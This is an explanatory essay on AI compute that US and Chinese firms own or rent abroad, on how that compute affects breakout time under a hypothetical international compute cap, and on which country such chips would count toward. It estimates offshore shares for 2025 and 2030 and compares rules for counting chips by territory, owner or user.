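# Offshore and rented AI compute in a United States–China breakout

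## Compute caps, breakout and control over a chip abroad

Offshore compute is AI computing power in one country that a company from another country owns, operates or uses. American firms own or use large data centers in the Gulf and in allied states. Chinese firms rent American-designed chips in Southeast Asia and Europe. Most of this is ordinary business. It would become a security problem if the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power each puts into AI, because either could then break the limit by using chips in other countries.

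As of December 2026, no agreement caps the compute that the United States or China may hold or use, so any account of how they would behave under a cap is an inference from events that took place without one.

### Chips and data centers

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and the newer B200. Data centers house them in servers, commonly eight to a server, and supply the electricity, cooling and fast cables that let thousands of chips work on one model together. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 chips to train GPT-4. Today's giant data centers are the size of small cities and draw whole power plants' worth of electricity, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral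 Codex Ten blog post on one proposed US–China deal. Their size and power use make them hard to hide.

Companies use accelerators for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until it performs well, and for inference, which is running the finished model for customers. Most accelerators can do both, so a cluster that answers customers' questions this week could train a new model next week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that even some of the chips now sold specifically for inference are not limited enough to rule out training.

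A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

### What a cap would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race toward superintelligence, has published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility, because inspectors can find and count chips but cannot see a training run from outside a building.

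*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a threshold can also refer to total FLOP, FLOP per second or a regulatory measure called total processing performance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of its chips that a company may use to make models more capable, without limiting how many chips it has. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Nearly all of these designs share a weakness, which Lifland (2026) states in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*: a violator can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Chips abroad are an obvious candidate, and it is unsettled whose cap they would count toward.

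All of this is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040*, its scenario in which Washington and Beijing strike a deal in 2029, as a recommendation and not a forecast. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Their request suggests that they thought a working cap was far off.

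The closest thing to a compute cap that has become regulation was a unilateral American measure, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips a middle tier of countries could import. It also required vetted cloud companies to keep at least 75% of their advanced compute in the most trusted countries, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes. The United States dropped the rule later that year.

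### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A compute cap could use a measure already in American export controls, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has used this measure since it rewrote them in October 2023, partly to simplify the calculations.

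The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion, so its TPP is 36,000. The formula multiplies by bit length because these chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Without that step, the same chip would have two ratings, and a seller could choose which one to quote.

Measured by TPP, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the draft agreement's allowance of 16 H100s comes to seven B200s. One ordinary server with eight B200s would exceed that allowance. TPP measures only peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect how much of that peak a training run gets.

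### Breakout and how long it takes

Breakout means leaving a compute cap, or secretly violating it, to train a model the cap forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to. For AI, breakout time is the time between deciding to break the cap and finishing the forbidden model. Other governments have that long to notice and respond.

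Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement allows a short breakout time. It lets existing chips keep running permitted models, so a country that withdrew might quickly build a forbidden one. They estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. Inspections are meant to catch secret violations but cannot prevent open ones. They would respond to open violations with sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the project.

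The training part of breakout time follows from a simple division:

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below one because chips wait for data, wait for each other and break down.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 36,000 B200s about 36 days at 40% utilization. Each chip peaks at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic ("dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and inflates the advertised figure), so together they peak at 8.1 × 10^19. At 40% utilization they deliver 3.24 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish the run in about 3.1 million seconds. At 30% utilization the run would take 48 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would take 18 days if utilization stayed at 40%.

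The same division explains the figure of 16 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft's ban begins.

Training time is only one term, however:

breakout time = time to obtain the chips + time to prepare them + time to connect them + training time

Obtaining can mean signing a rental contract, clearing out other customers, or buying chips and waiting for delivery. Preparing covers installation, software, testing and moving the training data. Connecting means linking the chips closely enough to work on one model, which may be trivial inside one building but hard across several countries. For a cluster that a firm already uses for training, the first three terms may be close to zero. For chips still on order, they could easily exceed the 36 days. Some steps can overlap, so adding the terms gives a somewhat high estimate.

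The formula also treats chips as interchangeable wherever they are, which holds only if they can work together. Progress in distributed training favors the violator by making that easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes to exempt small clusters from monitoring because they cannot host a large training run, but acknowledges that such progress may let someone combine several of them into one. A firm with modest holdings in four countries would benefit most from that.

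### Why the required FLOP keeps moving

The numerator is the least certain number in the formula. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), his explanation is that training methods have improved so fast that the compute used in a training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do.

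The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 discusses the regulatory implications in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but neither law limits the size of a run. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

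"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter. In the discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov works with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a supposition for Fable 5, and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger successor. These are an outsider's numbers. On the 36,000 B200s of the example, the various runs would take:

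| Training run | FLOP | Time on 36,000 B200s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest run at the draft agreement's ban | 10^24 | 9 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Scher and colleagues' figure) | 4 × 10^24 | 34 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B (Scher and colleagues' figure) | 5 × 10^24 | 43 hours |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 36 days |
| Fable 5 (Nesov's supposition) | 3 × 10^26 | 107 days |
| A larger successor (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | about 18 months |

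A single cluster can therefore be more than enough for one forbidden model but useless for another, depending on where dangerous capabilities begin, which nobody knows.

These figures also fall over time. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given level of capability drops threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 36 days to train on the example cluster would, a year later, take 12 days, or 36 days on 12,000 chips. A single invention can cut the requirement by more than a year of the trend does. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, because under a fixed FLOP cap alone, better methods would allow more capable models every year.

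Small clusters may gain less from this trend than the average suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the run. Its example, with invented numbers, is a technique that saves a tenth at 10^20 FLOP and gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. If many real improvements behave this way, a violator with little compute could not count on the full threefold gain a year.

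The final training run is only a fraction of the cost of a new model. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories spend so much of it on experiments, on generating training data and on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is scored on them. A country that has to discover a working training recipe therefore needs much more compute than one that already has a recipe and needs only enough for the final run. The formula does not include this extra compute.

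A violator also need not train a model from scratch. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, yet rose from 130 to about 140 points on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of the gain evidently came after pretraining, so it seems a state could take a model it had trained legally and do only the additional, forbidden training on chips abroad. It would then need only enough FLOP for that additional training, which would shorten the breakout.

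backslashN calls the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The reply seems right, but it gives negotiators little help, because they have to set a cap before anyone knows how much that is.

### Who has a hold on a chip abroad

The formula assumes that whoever wants the chips can use them until the run ends. When the chips are abroad, several parties can interfere with that use. For example, a Singaporean company might buy Nvidia servers, place them in a building in Malaysia, hire a contractor to run the site and rent the whole cluster to a Chinese AI laboratory.

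Malaysia is the host state. It controls the land, the power supply, the permits and the police, and it can enter the building regardless of the contracts. The Singaporean company owns the servers and has the right to sell them or ship them elsewhere. The contractor is the operator, and its staff hold the keys and the administrator accounts and could switch the machines off within minutes. The Chinese laboratory is the user. It decides what the chips compute, but it may never have sent anyone to the site, and it loses access if the connection fails. Once the training run is over, it can copy the weights home and keep the model even if its access is later cut off.

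The suppliers are Nvidia and the firms that provide software, spare parts and repairs. A supplier usually cannot shut off a chip it has already sold, but it can refuse replacements and updates, which harms a large cluster over months. The US government can forbid an American supplier from making the sale or providing the service.

Companies often fill several of these roles. Microsoft is owner, operator and user when it runs its own models in its own data center in Europe. The user's home state, where the user has its headquarters, has power over the chip only through the firms it can command. This gives three kinds of holding.

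Compute *owned abroad* belongs to a firm from the home state, which usually also operates it. The home government can give orders directly to the company that controls the compute, and the host state is the main party able to obstruct those orders. When a Chinese firm owns Nvidia chips, the American supplier can also obstruct the orders.

When compute is *rented from a home-state firm*, the provider and the customer are under the same government. For example, a Chinese laboratory might use a Chinese cloud company's site in Singapore. Beijing could instruct the company to remove its other customers and give the laboratory every chip at the site. The laboratory does not own the hardware, but that would hardly matter in a breakout.

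The home state has the least control over compute *rented from a third-country firm*, because it can command only the company renting the chips. The chips' owner answers to its own government and to the host government, and it needs to stay on good terms with its supplier to buy more chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia this way. A Chinese company that rents from an American owner is even more exposed, because the owner is subject to the government that the breakout is directed against.

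Sorting real companies into these kinds requires deciding which country each one belongs to. BIS goes by where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Under its 2023 rule, exporters to most countries outside a listed group that includes China could expect license approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the listed group. This test counts a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese, but not a Malaysian company that buys the chips for itself and rents them to a Chinese customer. That difference is a large part of why Chinese firms began renting chips.

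## How much American and Chinese AI compute lies abroad, now and by 2030

Most published estimates classify chips by only one of location, owner or user, so estimating offshore compute requires comparing several of them. At the end of 2025, about an eighth of the compute that American firms owned was probably outside the United States. Roughly a third of the compute that Chinese firms used was rented abroad. Both figures are rough, especially the Chinese one.

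The estimates measure compute in H100 equivalents. A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100 equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that running all of them would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), including cooling and other overhead.

These totals go out of date quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would sell around 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. Shares for the end of 2025 would then cover less than half of the chips that exist in December 2026.

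### Where the chips are

The best current estimate by location, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Epoch AI combines customs records with data on domestic production, which catches far more chips than searching for individual data centers.

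Customs records also have gaps, because they mix AI servers with ordinary ones and because countries record the same shipment differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report an even larger mismatch, with China recording 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan records as going to China. Part of this mismatch has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is shipped, so when a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

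A chip exported legally to Malaysia and then smuggled into China may still count toward the 18% of world compute credited to third countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of world compute. Correcting for it would barely change the American share but could reduce the third-country share by a sixth.

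Lists of known sites give similar results but cover much less of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China, but its list covered only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI has since replaced that dataset with a database of 99 large data centers, compiled from satellite images and permits. The sites have a combined 20.4 GW of facility power, and most are American. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. It generally includes only sites that should reach about 100 megawatts, so a rented cluster of a few thousand chips in Jakarta would not appear. The database is useful for judging the size of a known campus, but it is a poor basis for estimating national shares.

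Counts of buildings or countries are even weaker evidence. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator* relays figures that only 32 countries host specialized AI data centers and that the United States and China operate over 90% of them, which resemble the results of a University of Oxford count. Such a count gives a small facility the same weight as a gigawatt campus. Some country rankings also count planned clusters along with existing ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100 equivalents, about twice what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the total apparently includes clusters that did not yet exist.

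A chip that has been sold and shipped may not be running. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing decided whether to let them in. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so this stockpile is about as large as the median estimate of all smuggled compute.

### Why revenue booked in Singapore is a poor guide

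Nvidia breaks down its revenue by the customer's billing address, so its accounts don't reliably show where its chips are installed. A multinational can have its Singapore office pay for servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in another country. The Chinese business magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, reports that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 15% in late 2023 to about 22%, but that more than 99% of the equipment billed to Singapore did not stay there. Nvidia has also said that a billing address in Singapore does not mean delivery there.

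The billing data do not show where the equipment was installed. Caijing nevertheless concludes that big cloud companies sent it on to data centers across Southeast Asia, and takes the revenue as a sign of the region's boom. That conclusion fits badly with the customs estimate, in which all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's compute. If more than a fifth of Nvidia's sales had gone to Southeast Asia, very little would be left for Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf. Some of the chips billed to Singapore probably went to the United States.

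### What American firms own abroad

Ownership of the world's compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate starts from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia discloses that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center sales, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It assigns Google's own chips to Google and Amazon's to Amazon.

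Other American owners add several percentage points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes 615,000 H100 equivalents to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for December 2025. That is about 3% of the world total, and xAI owned most of it. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud (a company that mainly rents out accelerators), probably owned more than xAI, according to Epoch AI. Together they bring the American-owned share to at least 77%. Including smaller American clouds, ordinary companies and national laboratories, a reasonable estimate is 80%, or about 16 million H100 equivalents.

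Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where these chips are, but subtraction gives a minimum for the share abroad. If American firms own 80% of world compute and only 72% of world compute is in the United States, they must have at least 8% of world compute abroad, which is 10% of what they own. This minimum assumes that American firms own every chip in the United States, but they do not. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Every foreign-owned chip in the United States means one more American-owned chip abroad.

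If American firms owned all the compute outside the United States and China, their compute abroad would be 18% of the world total, or 22% of all American-owned compute. This upper bound is much too high. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls sovereign AI, meaning projects that foreign governments support and that companies mostly own. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's compute (an assumption), these projects hold around 9 of the 18 percentage points. The other 9 points would be 11% of American-owned compute.

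A central estimate of 12% therefore seems fair. That is about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, or 3 GW out of 24. The inputs come from different datasets with different end dates, and subtracting them magnifies small errors. If American firms own 77% of world compute instead of 80%, for example, the minimum drops from 10% to 6%. Anything from 6% to 20% is plausible.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very little of that. They rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, so the figure for American-owned compute already includes most of what they used. It excludes compute that American firms rent from foreign owners abroad. On the central estimate, foreign firms own about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in third countries. Local companies, governments and Chinese customers use much of this, so American firms probably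 rent well under a million.

### What Chinese firms use abroad

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese firms own much less, just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises this to about 8%, close to the 10% located in China according to customs records. Because these estimates are close, the amount of Chinese compute inside China is fairly well known, at somewhat under 2 million H100 equivalents.

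What Chinese firms rent is not. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so rentals disappear from the Chinese total. The most detailed attempt to add them is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy:

| Source of compute | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
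| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Rented chips make up 36% of the 2.8 million total. If the rest is held at its median, the low and high estimates for rentals give shares of 25% and 50%.

ChinaTalk calls the rental figure "the mother of all uncertainties". The figure comes from a simulation that assigns a range of sizes to each known project, such as the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, and then multiplies the sum to allow for unreported projects. The result depends heavily on that multiplier, which is a guess. A companion article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked backward from the needs of Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare numbers beforehand, but the second acknowledges guessing a good deal and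 says the estimates could both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, and the upper is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out, minus what American laboratories use. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, which would make rentals 27% of Chinese compute. The upper figure would be right only if nearly every unaccounted-for rental in the world were Chinese. It is so high mainly because cloud companies disclose so little. When ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, it got no answer.

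The simple share overstates the importance of this compute in one way and understates it in another. Some of the rented chips are in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centers and use them from abroad. Those chips would be useless in a breakout against Washington. But the chips in Southeast Asia are among the newest that Chinese firms can use, and firms rent them largely for training. Data center professionals told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train abroad and run the finished models at home. This compute also seems suited to large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that because of the delay in signals to and from China, but as a reader of its article objected, the chips in a training run need fast links to each other, which they can have inside a single building in Malaysia. Offshore chips are thus probably more than a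 third of what Chinese firms have for frontier training.

### American compute abroad in 2030

The projection starts from 24 GW of American-owned compute at the end of 2025, with 21 GW at home and 3 GW abroad. The share abroad in 2030 is then:

(3 + GW added abroad) ÷ (24 + GW added at home + GW added abroad)

Electricity forecasts are the best basis for estimating how much AI capacity the United States will add at home. Canary Media reports an S&P Global forecast that American data centers' demand could nearly triple by 2030 from about 313 terawatt-hours a year. The increase would be roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 68 GW. AI data centers draw about 70% of their capacity on average, so this would require about 98 GW of new capacity. If three quarters of that is for AI, the United States would add 73 GW of AI capacity.

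Some of those projects will be late and others will never be built, so the middle case assumes that companies complete three quarters of the 73 GW, or 55 GW. The case with the most trouble at home assumes 40 GW, somewhat more than the 30 GW by which an older forecast from IFP, a Washington think tank, expected American power generation to grow by 2030. IFP expected AI data centers worldwide to need over 130 GW more in the same period. Its forecast now looks too pessimistic, since companies probably added around 10 GW of AI capacity in the United States in 2026 alone.

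Additions abroad are harder to estimate because announcements far exceed what investors have paid for. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts American hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. At an assumed $40 billion per gigawatt, chips included, that would buy about half a gigawatt. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would exceed all the AI compute American firms now own abroad. Europe and Japan have customers and capital but less spare grid capacity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW would be about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's. The regional figures below are judgments that account for these limits.

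| GW | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added at home | 73 | 55 | 40 |
| Added in the Gulf | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Added in Europe | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Added in Asia and elsewhere | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Owned at home, 2030 | 94 | 76 | 61 |
| Owned abroad, 2030 | 8 | 15 | 26 |
| **Share of owned compute abroad** | **8%** | **16%** | **30%** |
| Rented from foreign owners abroad, 2030 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Share abroad, rented compute included | 9% | 20% | 37% |

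In the low case, American utilities connect new sites roughly on time, and war keeps investors out of the Gulf. The war with Iran has already shown that this risk is real. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but probably would not derail the worldwide buildout. In the middle case, grid delays in the United States are moderate and the Abu Dhabi campus is partly built.

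The high case combines long waits for grid connections, successful local opposition to American data centers, and a Gulf at peace. These conditions reinforce each other because both power and chips are scarce. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, found in May that chip production had begun to limit the buildout. A company that cannot get power in Virginia for chips it has already ordered has good reason to install them in Norway or Abu Dhabi, which raises the foreign total and lowers the domestic one.

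The split between owned and rented compute is the least certain part of the table. Gulf projects often combine a local builder with American operators and users, and a change in who finances the chips would move several gigawatts from one row to the other.

### Chinese compute abroad in 2030

At the end of 2025, Chinese firms had about 3 GW of AI compute at home and rented about 1.5 GW abroad, assuming the same 1.5 GW per million H100 equivalents.

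China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) of AI compute in the country in June 2026. It aims to reach 9,800 by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, these figures equal about 2.2 million and 9.9 million H100s. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the planned investment would pay for about 13 GW. Chip supply may well fall short of that. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

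| GW in 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 3 + 13 = 16 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Rented abroad | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Share abroad** | **3%** | **20%** | **50%** |

American policy is the main driver. The remote-access rule BIS issued on November 19, 2026 applies to data centers that serve Chinese companies, and its effects may already be visible. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants there are trying to sell their chips. The low case assumes that these effects continue and that China meets its domestic target.

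However, the Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute for five to seven years. In the middle case, most of those contracts continue but few new ones are allowed. In the high case, Washington relaxes or fails to enforce the rule, and Chinese chip production falls short of expectations. Chinese firms would then rent more than three times the 2.3 GW that all customers had contracted in Johor by 2026. That would be hard to reach, but the region's data centers have grown very fast. Johor had less than 0.4 GW under contract at the end of 2023.

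### Which country's breakout depends more on chips abroad

The United States has more compute at stake abroad than China in absolute terms. American firms owned about 1.9 million H100 equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, while Chinese firms rented about 1 million. The ranges overlap, but the gap should widen. The middle cases for 2030 are 15 GW for the United States and 3 GW for China.

Relative to its total compute, China now depends far more than the United States on chips located abroad. If each country could put all of its firms' compute into one run, the training-time formula implies that losing the offshore part would make an American run about 14% longer and a Chinese run about 56% longer. Real runs use a small part of a country's compute, and the United States has single sites large enough for most purposes. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.475 million H100 equivalents,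 more than the median estimate for everything Chinese firms rent abroad. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. An American laboratory would seldom need a foreign site for a forbidden run, but the best cluster available to a Chinese laboratory might be in Malaysia.

By 2030, losing offshore compute could slow the two countries by similar amounts. In the middle cases, it would lengthen an American run by 20% and a Chinese one by 25%, a difference well within the error of both estimates. If the remote-access rule holds and Chinese factories make as many chips as expected, the United States would depend more than China on chips abroad, in relative as well as absolute terms.

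## Whether offshore compute would count toward a national cap

A national cap needs a rule that assigns each chip to a country. If a Singaporean company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese laboratory, the chip could count as Malaysian, Singaporean or Chinese, depending on whether the rule goes by location, owner or user. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad would raise China's total from about 1.8 million H100 equivalents to 2.8 million.

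Negotiators could count compute toward the cap of the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its user. They could also count it toward both the owner's and the user's caps, so some chips would count twice.

In an invented example, country A's firms own 100 units of compute at home and 25 abroad, and rent 10 of those 25 to country B's firms. Country B's firms own 40 units at home and also rent 15 from owners in third countries. The total is 180 units.

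| Counting rule | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Units in neither total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Owner | 125 | 40 | 3.1 | 15 |
| User | 115 | 65 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Owner or user | 125 | 65 | 1.9 | 0 (10 count twice) |

Now suppose the agreement allows A 120 units and B 60. With the same chips and contracts, both countries comply if inspectors count by territory, only A exceeds its cap if they count by owner, and only B does if they count by user. Both exceed their caps if inspectors count all the compute a country owns or uses.

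### How each rule works

A **territorial** rule counts the compute inside a country's borders, whoever owns or uses it. Both countries benefit, but B benefits more for its size, because 25 of the 65 units its firms use go uncounted, compared with 15 of the 115 that A's firms use. A firm that has reached the limit at home can evade it without deception by building or renting compute in a neighboring country. Inspectors have the easiest job under this rule because they need to find the buildings, enter them and count the chips, but don't need to read any contracts.

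**Owner.** This rule counts the compute a country's firms own anywhere in the world. B benefits, because its firms use 65 units and only 40 count. A has to count 10 units that B is using. The obvious way to evade the rule is to sell chips and rent them back. If A's firms sold their 25 foreign units to a company in the host state and rented back the 15 they use, A's total would fall to 100 and its firms would have as much compute as before.

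Inspectors would need invoices, asset registers, leases, and share registers that show each company's ultimate parent. Joint ventures and chips owned by financing companies would cause disputes. Still, ownership is fairly easy to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners, which leaves room for a hidden project.

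**User.** This rule measures the compute that a country's firms can use. A benefits because the 10 units its firms rent to B don't count toward A's total, even though those firms could take them back when the contract ends. The agreement would have to define a user as whoever decides what the chips compute. Otherwise, everyone who asks a chatbot a question would count as a user.

It would also have to specify a period. If inspectors averaged use over a year, a firm that rented 120 units for one month would count as using 10, although a month may be long enough for a forbidden training run. Counting total operations would avoid this problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware capacity. Authorities could enforce a cap on operations by allocating time on central cloud systems, or with chips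 that count their own operations. They could enforce a hardware cap with a central registry and chips that verify their location. A user rule fits a cap on operations better than a hardware cap, because a provider can attribute each operation to the customer who ordered it.

If the cap counted compute by who uses it, a firm could evade it by having a company from a third country sign the rental contract and pass on the access. Inspectors would need to check contracts, payment records and account logs often, because a provider can quickly reassign a cluster. Even then, the real customer may be hard to identify.

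Under an owner-or-user rule, a chip counts toward a country's cap if the country's firms own it or use it. The 10 units that A's firms rent to B's firms therefore count toward both caps. This is reasonable in an agreement about breakout, since B's firms can use those chips now and A's firms may be able to take them back later. The rule is also harder to evade, because a firm would need both an owner and a nominal customer from third countries. Inspectors would need to see more records, but they could check them against each other. If A's firms declare 10 units rented to B's firms and B's firms declare only 6, the firms would have to explain the difference.

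The main cost would fall on cloud companies. Chips rented to B's firms would use up part of A's allowance, so A's government would have a reason to stop the rentals. The national totals would also add up to 190 units, when only 180 exist.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest attempt to count compute toward a national cap was the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). As an export control, it set no limit on compute inside the United States, but writing it required deciding which country each chip should be attributed to.

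The rule left buyers in the United States and 18 allied places largely free to import advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse licenses for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. BIS could double the allocation for a government that gave security assurances.

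BIS wanted these countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier. But 22,000 B200s at 40% utilization would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 59 days, according to the training-time formula. Most Claude models of 2026 needed less compute than that, according to Kaplan, so better training methods would have made the allocation too large to keep these countries short of the frontier before it expired.

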